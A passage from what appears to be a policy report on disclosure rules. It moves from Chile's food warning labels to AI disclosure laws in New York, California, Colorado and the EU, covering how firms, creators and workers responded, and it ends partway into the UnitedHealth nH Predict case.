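Chile uses a much harsher label. Since June 2016, packaged food has had to carry a black stop sign for each limit it exceeds on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams, and the government tightened them in 2018 and 2019. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereal under the first limits, using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers.

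Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to cereals without one. This overstates the sales lost because shoppers who gave up a labelled cereal often bought an unlabelled one, which lowered sales in one group and raised them in the other. If every lost sale went to an unlabelled cereal and the two groups were the same size, labelled cereals would have lost only about 13% of their sales. The Kickstarter result may be overstated for the same reason, because some backers may have moved their money from AI-related projects to others.

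The loss of sales depended on what shoppers had believed about the cereal. Cereals that people had thought were high in calories lost some sales at first but recovered within about six months. Those that people had thought were fairly healthy lost about 40% of sales relative to unlabelled cereals and did not recover. An AI notice may likewise do the most lasting harm to bots that customers had taken for people.

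Manufacturers changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, eight of them to about 350 calories. Of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. *Beyond Consumer Switching* (Alé-Chilet and Moshary, 2022) also found that cereals clustered just below the limits. According to Chicago Booth's summary of this research, *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*, the share of the market under the calorie limit rose from 13% just before the law to 28% just after.

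Reformulation accounts for roughly half of the law's effect on cereal. Alé-Chilet and Moshary found that the calorie content of the cereal people bought fell by 4%. Chicago Booth attributes "about half" of this drop to shoppers who switched cereals and "more than half" to those who kept buying a cereal that had been reformulated. These shares can't both be exact, but they suggest a fairly even split.

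Barahona and colleagues reached a similar result using a model of the cereal market, which they used to calculate how much better off the law made shoppers, counting price, taste and health. If manufacturers had changed nothing, the labels would have been worth $0.27 a year to the average shopper, who spent about $25 a year on cereal. If manufacturers could change only their prices, the gain would have been $0.25, because unlabelled cereals would have become more expensive. When manufacturers could also change their recipes, the gain was $0.46. The new recipes added $0.21, a little under half of the total, even though they raised production costs by about 4.4% of the average price of cereal.

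The model assumes that reformulated cereals taste the same. Some manufacturers replaced sugar with artificial sweeteners, which the warnings don't cover, and Chicago Booth notes that their effect on health is unclear. The law also banned advertising labelled food to children under 14 and selling it in schools. A manufacturer that brought a cereal below the limits avoided these bans as well as the stop-sign label, so the label alone might have led to fewer new recipes.

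Even a healthier recipe can lead people to eat more sugar. Alé-Chilet and Moshary imagine that Kellogg's cuts the sugar in Froot Loops from 12 grams a serving to 9. Someone who switches to them from Frosted Flakes, which have 10 grams, eats less sugar, but someone who switches from Cheerios, which are assumed to have none, eats more. Shoppers can tell from a missing stop sign only that a cereal is below the limit, not how far below. In Barahona and colleagues' model, shoppers benefited from the law's effect on calories, but its effect on sugar alone left them slightly worse off because so many sugary cereals moved just under the limit.

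### Why yogurt changed and biscuits did not

*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to the rest of the supermarket. After the law, shoppers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar spent, partly because they chose different products and partly because manufacturers changed the products. Among products above the limits, manufacturers reformulated nearly all the yogurts but only 5% of the cookies.

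Sweeteners can replace sugar cheaply in yogurt and juice. Sugar also gives cookies bulk, and they may crumble without it. Manufacturers were more likely to reformulate when a product was already near the limit and when a label would reduce its sales more. When the limits became stricter, products again clustered below them, but only in categories where a new recipe was cheap. Coca-Cola took until September 2017, more than a year after the warnings began, to bring regular Fanta and Sprite below the first sugar limit.

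Because the same limits applied to every kind of solid food, many of the labels were useless for comparing similar products. In categories that made up 59% of spending, either almost all products had a label or almost none did. Shoppers rarely responded to the labels by switching categories, for instance from cereal to eggs, so a warning on every product in an aisle gave them little help.

The best limit also depends on whether firms change their recipes in response. In a simplified version of Barahona and colleagues' cereal model, where shoppers are uncertain only about sugar, a limit of 16.5 grams helps shoppers most if recipes are fixed, but 8.5 grams is best if manufacturers can reformulate. The lower limit is less useful for telling cereals apart, but it gives manufacturers a reason to remove more sugar.

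### Small food makers and the American nutrition label

In 1990, Congress passed a law requiring a standard nutrition table on American packaged food, which took effect in May 1994. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* (Moorman, Du and Mela, 2005) found that the law had no general effect on how firms responded, but that large and small firms responded differently.

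After the nutrition labelling law took effect, more firms with a small market share left their food categories, and leading firms gained a larger advantage in getting their products into shops, according to INFORMS's *Study Finds New Nutrition Labels Inadvertently Hurt Competition in Food Industry* (2005). Christine Moorman said the team had expected labels to let firms "compete more honestly". Small firms may have left because testing a recipe and redesigning a package cost about the same for a small brand as for a large one. They may also have found it harder to pay for a new recipe if the nutrition table made their product look bad.

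This differs from the problem Castro's electrician faces, because a nutrition table carries no stigma. A rule can drive out small firms just by being expensive to follow, and lawmakers would make that more likely if they replaced a three-word AI notice with a set of measurements.

### Why a yes-or-no label gives firms less reason to improve

European food companies responded to GM labels by removing GM ingredients, while Chilean cereal makers only reduced sugar. Part of the reason is that cereal makers can sell cereal with 22 grams of sugar instead of 25, but a company that halves the GM soy in its margarine still needs the label unless only the permitted trace remains.

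Suppose one cereal has 24 grams of sugar per 100 grams and another has 40. Removing x grams lowers the maker's profit by 0.1x²%, because each gram is harder to replace than the last. The table compares three rules, using invented numbers. Under the first, the maker prints the amount of sugar on the front, and each gram it removes attracts enough customers to raise profit by 1%. Under the second, a cereal with more than 22.5 grams carries a warning that reduces profit by 20%. Under the third, any cereal containing sugar carries a notice that also reduces profit by 20%.

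| Sugar before the rule | With the amount on the front | With a warning above 22.5 g | With a notice reading "contains sugar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 g | 19 g | 22.5 g | 24 g |
| 40 g | 35 g | 40 g | 40 g |

When the amount of sugar is on the front, both makers remove 5 grams, because removing a sixth would cost more than it brings in. The first maker avoids the warning by removing 1.5 grams, which costs only 0.2% of its profit. The second would have to remove 17.5 grams, which would cost 31% of its profit, so it accepts the warning and changes nothing. The notice doesn't change either recipe, because removing all the sugar would cost the first maker 58% of its profit and the second more than it earns. If the notice reduced profit by 60% instead of 20%, the first maker would remove all its sugar. A yes-or-no label such as "made with AI" therefore leads firms either to change nothing or to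 give up the ingredient.

American and English restaurants post exact calorie counts but hardly changed their existing dishes, whereas Chile's cruder warnings led manufacturers to change many recipes, even though exact numbers should in theory work best. This is probably because restaurants gain very little from each calorie they remove when only about one adult in seven uses the numbers. Chile's warnings, which look like stop signs, are hard to miss, and manufacturers could see them reduce sales. Disclosure improves a product only if the firm can improve the label gradually and customers care enough about the difference to make the work profitable.

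### An AI label that works like a calorie count

An AI disclosure could work like a calorie count if it measured how well the AI performs. Suppose the retailer had to tell customers what share of its complaint decisions were wrong. If it improved the model and the share fell from 8% to 6%, customers would see a better number, so the retailer would have a reason to improve its AI rather than stop using it.

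The rule would also need to cover decisions made by people. If staff got 10% of complaints wrong and the AI got 8% wrong, a rule that covered only AI decisions would let the retailer avoid publishing its error rate by going back to staff, who make more mistakes. If the rule covered every complaint decision, the retailer would still have to publish its error rate after moving the AI to another stage of the work.

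Mexican pension companies lowered their official index by cutting the fee that counted most toward it, and a retailer could lower its error rate in a similar way. Suppose it decides 10,000 complaints a year and gets 800 wrong, an error rate of 8%. If it also counts 10,000 questions about opening hours, all of which the bot answers correctly, the rate falls to 4%.

Publishing the share of decisions that customers overturn on appeal doesn't require the retailer to look for its own mistakes, but it gives the retailer a reason to discourage appeals. If half of the 800 customers with a wrong decision appeal and win, the published share is 4%. If the retailer moves the appeal form to a page that few people find, and only one in ten of those customers appeals and wins, the share falls to 0.8%. The retailer would look more accurate, although its decisions were no better and 320 fewer customers had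 theirs corrected. Publishing the share of appeals that succeed instead would remove some of the reward for hiding the form, but the retailer could still lower that figure by rejecting good appeals.

An outside auditor could prevent much of this by rechecking a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. If the true error rate were 8%, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of it. That is close enough to expose a retailer that published 0.8%, but not to reliably distinguish 8% from 6%, so rewarding small improvements would take a larger sample. Checking these decisions would also be harder than checking calories, which a laboratory can measure, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a customer with a broken boiler deserved a refund.

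Lawmakers could copy Chile and require a warning on any AI system with an error rate above, say, 5%. More customers would notice a warning than a percentage. But firms at 6% would do just enough to get below the limit, firms at 20% might do nothing, and a firm at 2% could save money by letting its rate rise to 4.9%. A single limit for every use of AI would also repeat Chile's problem with categories, because it might put a warning on nearly every system that does difficult work and on none that give out opening hours. Separate limits for each type of work would be more useful, but somebody would have to set and revise them as the models improved.

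Small firms would have trouble with any of these measures. If an electrician's AI answers 30 customers a month, one mistake changes its monthly error rate by more than 3 percentage points, so the rate would reflect luck more than the AI's accuracy.

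## How firms, creators and workers have responded to AI disclosure rules

New York City already requires some employers to publish a figure for how well their AI performs. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has covered certain software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers that use it must get an independent audit every year, post a summary online and tell the people they screen that the software is being used. The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

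An employer with a bad ratio could get better software. It could also stop using its software, hide it, or use it in a way the law doesn't cover.

### Hiring software in New York City

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each search. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* (Cybersecurity Law Report, 2023) cites studies in which about 75% of large companies used such hiring software. If the same share of these 267 employers used it, that would be about 200 employers, 93% of which posted no audit.

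The employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Under the city's rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Each employer decides whether it meets any of these conditions, and outsiders can't see how it weighs a score. An employer with no audit on its website may use no software, use software in an exempt way, or be breaking the law. The paper calls this "null compliance". The students may also have missed some notices, because employers can send them directly to applicants and the students didn't apply for jobs.

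Suppose an employer ranks applicants by giving 40% of the weight to a software score, 35% to experience and 25% to an interview. It has to publish an audit. If it changes the weights to 34%, 35% and 31%, it no longer has to publish one, although the software still accounts for about a third of the result. This change would be displacement. Applicants might gain a little from the software's smaller role, but they would no longer learn whether it favours one group over another.

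It is unclear whether any employer has done this. Paul White, an auditor, told Fleischer-Black that several clients set their audits aside after the city changed a definition in its final rules of April 2023. The clients said that people were involved enough in their decisions that the law didn't apply. But White doesn't describe any change in how they hired, so they may have used AI just as they did before the definition changed. Some of these employers might also be wrong about the law. The lawyer K.C. Halm argues that if software rejects most of the applicants and leaves 30 for a recruiter to read, the first cut arguably rests on the score alone, so the employer needs an audit.

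*Null Compliance* reports replies from 26 employers, 23 of which said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City because of the law. A lawyer told Fleischer-Black that other companies had discussed doing the same, but did not know whether they had done so.

The evidence of concealment is stronger, but second-hand. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for audits of software that the law covers, then declined to post the audits. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were that low. One employer took down an audit that contained two such ratios, although the employer may have stopped using the software.

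Employers have a good reason not to post bad results. The fine for posting nothing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, but a low ratio could help rejected applicants win much more in a discrimination case. This disclosure penalty comes from lawsuits, not from customers who dislike AI, so it won't necessarily shrink as people get used to AI.

New York City did little to make it riskier for employers not to disclose. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in what 32 companies posted, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material.

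The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and it testified that it had not received many. But when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. If it carries them out, some employers may post audits they have withheld, and others may look harder for an exemption.

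### The checkbox on New York's layoff notices

New York employers must file a form with the state Department of Labor at least 90 days before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* explains that employers who tick the box must then say whether the technology was AI.

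After a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box blaming AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. On 3 December 2026, Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, again reported no notices that cited AI.

If AI or automation had contributed to the layoffs at one in 50 of these companies, and all of them had answered honestly, the chance of no ticks among 160 companies would be about 4%. So either such layoffs are very rare in New York or some companies are not reporting them. The first explanation is hard to believe because employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, according to figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Giella quotes.

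But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The national total doesn't show how many of the cuts were in New York, and most of the 160 companies filed before AI became such a common explanation. A company may also exaggerate AI's role when it talks to investors, because replacing staff with software sounds better than losing customers. And companies can honestly disagree about what "contributed" means on the form. A company that dismisses 60 people because it expects AI to do their work next year might reasonably leave the box empty. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

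The checkbox can't reveal displacement, because it records why people lost their jobs, not where the company uses AI. But it shows that a regulator's record can be empty even when customers aren't involved. A company may still worry about how its staff, unions and the press will react if it ticks the box, and it risks little by leaving the box blank if nobody checks.

Other states will soon provide a comparison. Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October 2026. California's begins in July 2027, and the state must publish quarterly totals. If companies that left the box on New York's form empty report AI layoffs in those states, the problem is probably New York's form or its enforcement.

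### Political videos and California's detection tools

Political advertisements are easier to study than hiring software because anyone can watch them. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, 48% of which carried a disclaimer (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By early September, it had found at least 164, on which campaigns and other groups had spent just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October, the count had reached 220 videos, more than 70% of which did not disclose the AI (Fortune, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...*, October 2026).

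The share with a disclaimer fell from about half to less than 30%, but this doesn't prove that campaigns became more secretive. The researchers find AI advertisements by following news reports, looking for visible signs of AI and searching for disclaimers. The disclaimer search easily finds labelled advertisements, but all three methods may miss a convincing unlabelled one. The true share without a label is therefore probably higher than 70%, and the May figure may also have understated it.

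Many of the unlabelled videos were also legal. Federal law requires no AI label on political advertisements. More than 30 states had some law on the subject by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, but the most common kind requires a disclaimer only on deepfakes. Even in those states, a campaign that generates a picture of an empty factory instead of buying a photo may not have to label it. To count the violations, somebody would have to check what each video shows against the law of each state where it ran.

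OPB (2026) reported in July that the Oregon Secretary of State's office was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a Republican congressional primary, broke a two-year-old disclosure law with videos on social media. Investigators can start with the videos, but they would have had much less evidence if a campaign had used AI only to choose which voters to call.

The videos are poor evidence that disclosure rules push AI out of view. Campaigns had a reason to avoid the label, since viewers in the political consultants' experiment turned against an advertisement as soon as a disclaimer appeared. They could have limited AI to internal work, but many used it in videos for voters and left the label off, often legally. These counts cannot show whether more campaigns would have kept their AI use internal under a strict national rule.

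California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to offer free tools for reading hidden marks, and the early problem has been that some tools are missing. *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported this sixteen days after the law took effect. A covered provider without a tool is breaking the law. Its image generator is still on public sale, so the AI hasn't moved out of public view, but viewers can't read the marks. There appears to be no public count yet of how many providers comply, and some of those without a tool in August may have been late.

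### People who made images and expected a label

Disclosure rules can also change how people use AI in work that they do disclose. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, published in Information Systems Research, Jussupow, Bauer and colleagues had participants make images with an AI image generator, and varied whether participants expected their audience to learn about the AI. They also examined whether it mattered if the audience were experts or laypeople, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity*. They measured effort by the number and length of each person's prompts and the minutes spent. In an early version of the study, described in eflab's *All just in your head?*, graduate design students made the images and a separate group judged them online.

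Rhine-Main Universities report that most people who expected their AI use to be disclosed to a lay audience put less of themselves into the image and left more of the work to the AI. They seem to have feared that viewers would give them no credit for their own ideas. The resulting images mostly reflected the AI's creativity, and viewers noticed this whether or not they saw a label.

This is the reverse of withdrawal, because the participants kept the AI and gave up part of their own role. If an image will carry the same AI label after two minutes of work as after two hours, the label gives its maker no reason to spend the extra time. Wording that describes the person's contribution might restore some of that incentive, as the better funding for specific disclosures on Kickstarter suggests.

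The study can't show how often artists would respond to a label by giving up AI or hiding their use of it, because participants had to use the image generator and the researchers controlled what the audience would learn. Professional illustrators can work without AI, or use it without disclosing it. They also have reputations to protect, which might make them work harder on a labelled image rather than less.

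### Consultants whose managers knew about ChatGPT

Workers who disclose AI use often disclose it to a manager who also decides on pay and workloads. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* ran its experiment at a large consulting firm during a training course for 130 managers, 92 of whom completed it. The researchers hired two master's students with consulting experience as junior analysts. The analysts wrote four project proposals for invented clients without using AI, then revised each one with ChatGPT. Managers read both versions of a proposal, rated their quality from 1 to 7 and guessed how many hours the analysts had spent. Only 43 of the managers learned which version had involved ChatGPT.

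The table gives the results, with the difference in hours calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Managers not told | Managers told |
|---|---|---|
| Extra quality points for the ChatGPT version | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Estimated hours for the ChatGPT version, compared with the other | About 8% more | About 27% fewer |
| Thought the ChatGPT version had involved ChatGPT | 78% | 84% |
| Thought the version without ChatGPT had involved it | 73% | 44% |

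The clearest result is that disclosure lowered managers' estimates of how long a proposal took to prepare. With disclosure, a proposal that a manager would otherwise have guessed took ten hours looked like a little over seven hours' work. An analyst whose manager sets workloads by such guesses would get more work, or less pay for the same job.

The effect on quality is less certain. The ChatGPT version had a clear advantage when managers didn't know ChatGPT had been used (0.39) and no clear advantage when they did (0.17), but the difference between those two results could be due to chance. The advantage may not have come from ChatGPT, because the analysts made the ChatGPT version by revising the first version, and a second round of work would probably have improved the proposals anyway. They also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models.

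Even when the managers learned that a proposal had involved no AI, they said in 44% of their answers that it had. Analysts may therefore get little credit for avoiding AI, and a manager who suspects everybody gives them less reason to avoid it or to hide their use of it.

The experiment shows an incentive to conceal AI use, but analysts had no chance to do so because the researchers decided what each manager would learn. An employer could weaken the incentive by judging analysts on the quality of a proposal rather than how long it seems to have taken. Some managers may already do this. Among managers who did not mark down the hours, the more experienced ones rated the disclosed ChatGPT version higher, but this result is based on only 58 ratings.

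### Freelancers who wait for clients to ask

Freelancers can decide what to tell a client about their AI use, at least until the client sets a rule. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers about what they disclose. The largest group, 16 of them, mentioned AI only if a client asked. Five disclosed it openly from the start, and three said they would not disclose it. The other 17 decided case by case or disclosed it with reassurances, such as that they had checked the work themselves.

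The researchers then surveyed 100 other freelancers and 145 clients. Only 8.6% of the freelancers said they would volunteer that they had used AI, while 25.9% of clients expected them to. About 54% of freelancers and 41% of clients thought disclosure was unnecessary.

Most freelancers in the study kept quiet about using AI because they thought it was too ordinary to mention, not because they were afraid. One compared disclosing it to telling a boss which email program they use. Almost two-thirds also believed that clients could usually recognise AI work, though clients were much less confident that they could. Freelancers who think the client already knows are not trying to hide their AI use, but the client may end up just as uninformed as if they were.

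By contrast, FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* cites a 2025 workplace survey in which nearly half of employees concealed their use of AI, often because they worried about looking lazy or incompetent. Employees may have more to fear from a boss they see every day than freelancers do from a client they may never work for again. But neither survey compares people who have to disclose AI use with people who don't, so neither can show that a disclosure rule makes people hide it. The job-application experiments described earlier are better evidence on that point.

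In the last stage, Hwang and colleagues showed 100 more freelancers AI policies that real clients had written. The freelancers were more willing to volunteer their AI use when a policy encouraged AI. When a policy banned it, they often said they would keep quiet, since disclosure would only prove that they had broken the rule. Clients with bans expected and wanted freelancers who used AI to say so. The freelancers were only saying what they would do, but their answers suggest that a duty to disclose works badly alongside a ban, because disclosure would then most hurt the people with the most to disclose.

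Freelancers also misread the policies. Many clients allow AI only for "minor" tasks. Freelancers consistently counted drafting emails as minor, but clients considered a message to customers major. A freelancer can therefore break a policy while believing they are following it, much as a New York employer can sincerely decide that its hiring software isn't covered. Freelancers who had already worked under written AI policies understood new ones better, so some of this non-disclosure may disappear with practice. Examples of what to disclose would probably help more than stricter penalties.

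### Where AI moved and where only the label was missing

The table sorts the cases by the response that fits them best.

| Case | Closest response | Did AI move to a role that needs no disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City employers that say people make the decision | Displacement, if they changed how they hire | Unknown |
| Employer that stopped using the software for New York City jobs | Withdrawal | No |
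| Employers that paid for an audit and did not post it | Concealment | No |
| Companies that left the layoff box empty | Concealment or honest answers | The form can't show this |
| Unlabelled political videos | Non-compliance in some cases, legal silence in others | No |
| Missing detection tools in California | Non-compliance | No |
| Image makers who expected a label | More AI and less human work | No |
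| Consultants in the ChatGPT experiment | An incentive to conceal | The experiment didn't test this |
| Freelancers who wait for clients to ask | Silence, and concealment where a client requires disclosure | No |

Missing labels are much easier to find than displacement. A researcher can see that a website or video has no notice. To detect displacement, the researcher has to know how the firm used AI before the rule and how it uses AI now, including uses it doesn't have to disclose. Kickstarter's disclosures and Steam's form don't help much, because if a studio switches from generated characters to generated concept art, its games may stop appearing among those that disclose AI.

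The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies tracks the same firms' use of AI in each part of their business before and after a disclosure rule. The study of Indian insurance agents could detect displacement because the shoppers recorded every policy that agents recommended, including policies with no disclosure rule. A similar study of AI would cover the AI a retailer uses to rank complaints as well as the AI in its chat window. Without such a study, researchers cannot tell whether a retailer that takes down its chatbot has gone back to human agents or given those agents a model to draft their replies.

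New York may start to collect some of this information. The AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in the state to report every year on what they use AI for, how people oversee it, and how it affects jobs. The legislature passed the bill in 2026, and in late August its sponsors were urging Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

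The reports would come too late to show how advertisers used AI before New York's synthetic performer law took effect in June 2026. They could be a starting point for studying later rules if companies answer more fully than they have on the layoff form.

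## Which AI uses are still overseen after customers stop seeing them

If the retailer moved its model from the chat window to ranking complaints, regulators might still oversee that use, mostly under laws unrelated to AI labels.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties apply whether or not customers ever encounter the AI. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to put trained people with real authority in charge of overseeing the system and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the authorities. An employer must tell workers before using such a system on them. The deployer must also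 tell people when a high-risk system is used in a decision about them, even if it only helps someone make that decision.

The retailer would have all these duties if it used software to score warehouse staff for dismissal, but not if it used software to rank complaints, because customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the retailer moved its model from the chat to the complaint queue, the chatbot rule would therefore stop applying to the model, and the high-risk rules would still not apply.

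None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and the setting up of national authorities were behind schedule. Article 50, which covers chatbots and deepfakes, started on time. So for 16 months, a chatbot that gives out opening hours must be identified as AI, while software that rejects job applicants or borrowers is not subject to any of the high-risk duties.

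Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. Suppose a software company first sells a CV-ranking program in November 2027. Under the amended Act, it can sell the same program to new employers in 2029, and neither the company nor the employers will have to meet the high-risk duties until the company significantly changes the program's design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Software companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor. It may be hard to call the changes minor if the product is built on a language model that the company replaces every few months.

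Under the amendment, a provider that judges its own system exempt from the high-risk duties will still have to enter it in an EU database and write down its reasons, which an authority can ask to see. By contrast, an employer that considers itself exempt from New York City's Local Law 144 leaves no record. The EU database will at least give inspectors a list of companies that have claimed the exemption, but only once the rules on what counts as high-risk apply.

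### Laws that already cover hiring, credit and complaints

The postponement did not change data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes personal data, so it covers the complaint ranking as well as hiring and credit. A company has to tell people what it uses their data for. Even if customers never read the privacy notice that mentions the ranking, a data protection authority can demand information about how the system works.

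The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid this by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank may therefore have to meet the GDPR's conditions even if an employee signs the refusal. Waiting an extra week for help with a boiler is probably not significant enough to count.

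Discrimination law also applies, so if hiring software puts women at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it, the employer may be liable whether or not any applicant knew about the software. This is hard to prove because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. The logs that employers must keep from December 2027 should help. Until then, equality bodies can use any existing powers to request information, which the amendment doesn't change. Member states can also give workers more protection against their employers' AI than the Act does, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

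Hiring and credit systems are therefore overseen in the EU today, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Routine oversight is missing: trained overseers, logs, and a notice that would tell people they have something to complain about.

### How much human involvement is enough in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, has adopted rules on automated decisions, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. A business has to tell people before it automates such a decision, explain on request how it reached the decision and, in many cases, let people opt out.

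These rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. They don't cover a business if the person who decides knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the agency dropped that provision.

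Two recruiters might receive the same score for the same applicant. One reads the CV and sometimes overrules the score, while the other accepts every score without reading the CV. Under the privacy rules, only the second recruiter's employer owes the applicant notice. An employer can therefore avoid the notice legally by paying for proper review. Applicants would lose the notice but have their CVs read by a person, which many would probably consider a good exchange. However, the employer judges its own reviews, and an applicant can't tell which kind of recruiter handled the application.

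Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered software that helps a person make decisions about hiring or promotion, so using a human recruiter does not exempt the software. Employers must keep the related records for four years. In January 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta had already warned that existing civil rights, privacy and consumer law applies to AI in hiring and lending, according to an article by lawyers at Fisher Phillips on the website of SHRM, a human resources association.

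Colorado weakened its AI law before it took effect. The broad act it passed in 2024 was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, so the original never will (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

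DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops the requirement to assess a system's impact, and links the change to worries about overregulation and to the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws. The remaining duties are mostly about transparency. Companies will have to provide notices and documentation when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, and the law firm Proskauer advises employers to work out which of their tools that covers.

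Colorado's rule still applies in more cases than California's. The employer in the last section no longer needed an audit in New York City after it cut the weight of its software score to 34%. That weight would probably count as a material influence in Colorado. In California, the same employer could avoid the privacy notice if its recruiters did their job properly.

| Rule | Start | Does human involvement take a system outside the rule? | What it provides |
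|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses | Only if the provider can claim an exemption, which it must register | Logs, trained overseers and notices |
| EU data protection law on automated decisions | In force | Not if the person draws strongly on a score | An explanation and, in many cases, human review |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the person properly reviews the output | Notice, an explanation and often an opt-out |
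| California employment rules | October 2025 | No | Records for four years |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Probably not, if the tool materially influences the decision | Notices, documentation and consumer rights |

None of these rules depends on contact with a customer, but most leave out the complaint ranking because how soon a shop replies is not the kind of decision they cover. That seems reasonable for a complaint about a sofa, but the same kind of software can do far more harm when it sorts claims for medical care.

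### UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

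Patients learned about the program from journalists. In 2023, the health news site STAT published an investigation based partly on internal documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, employees had almost no room to disagree with the program, but if it applied to an employee's average, they could still extend one patient's stay by shortening another's. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, says staff who missed the target risked discipline.

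Lokken's estate and other patients sued in November 2023. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the company that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the program is "a guide" to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

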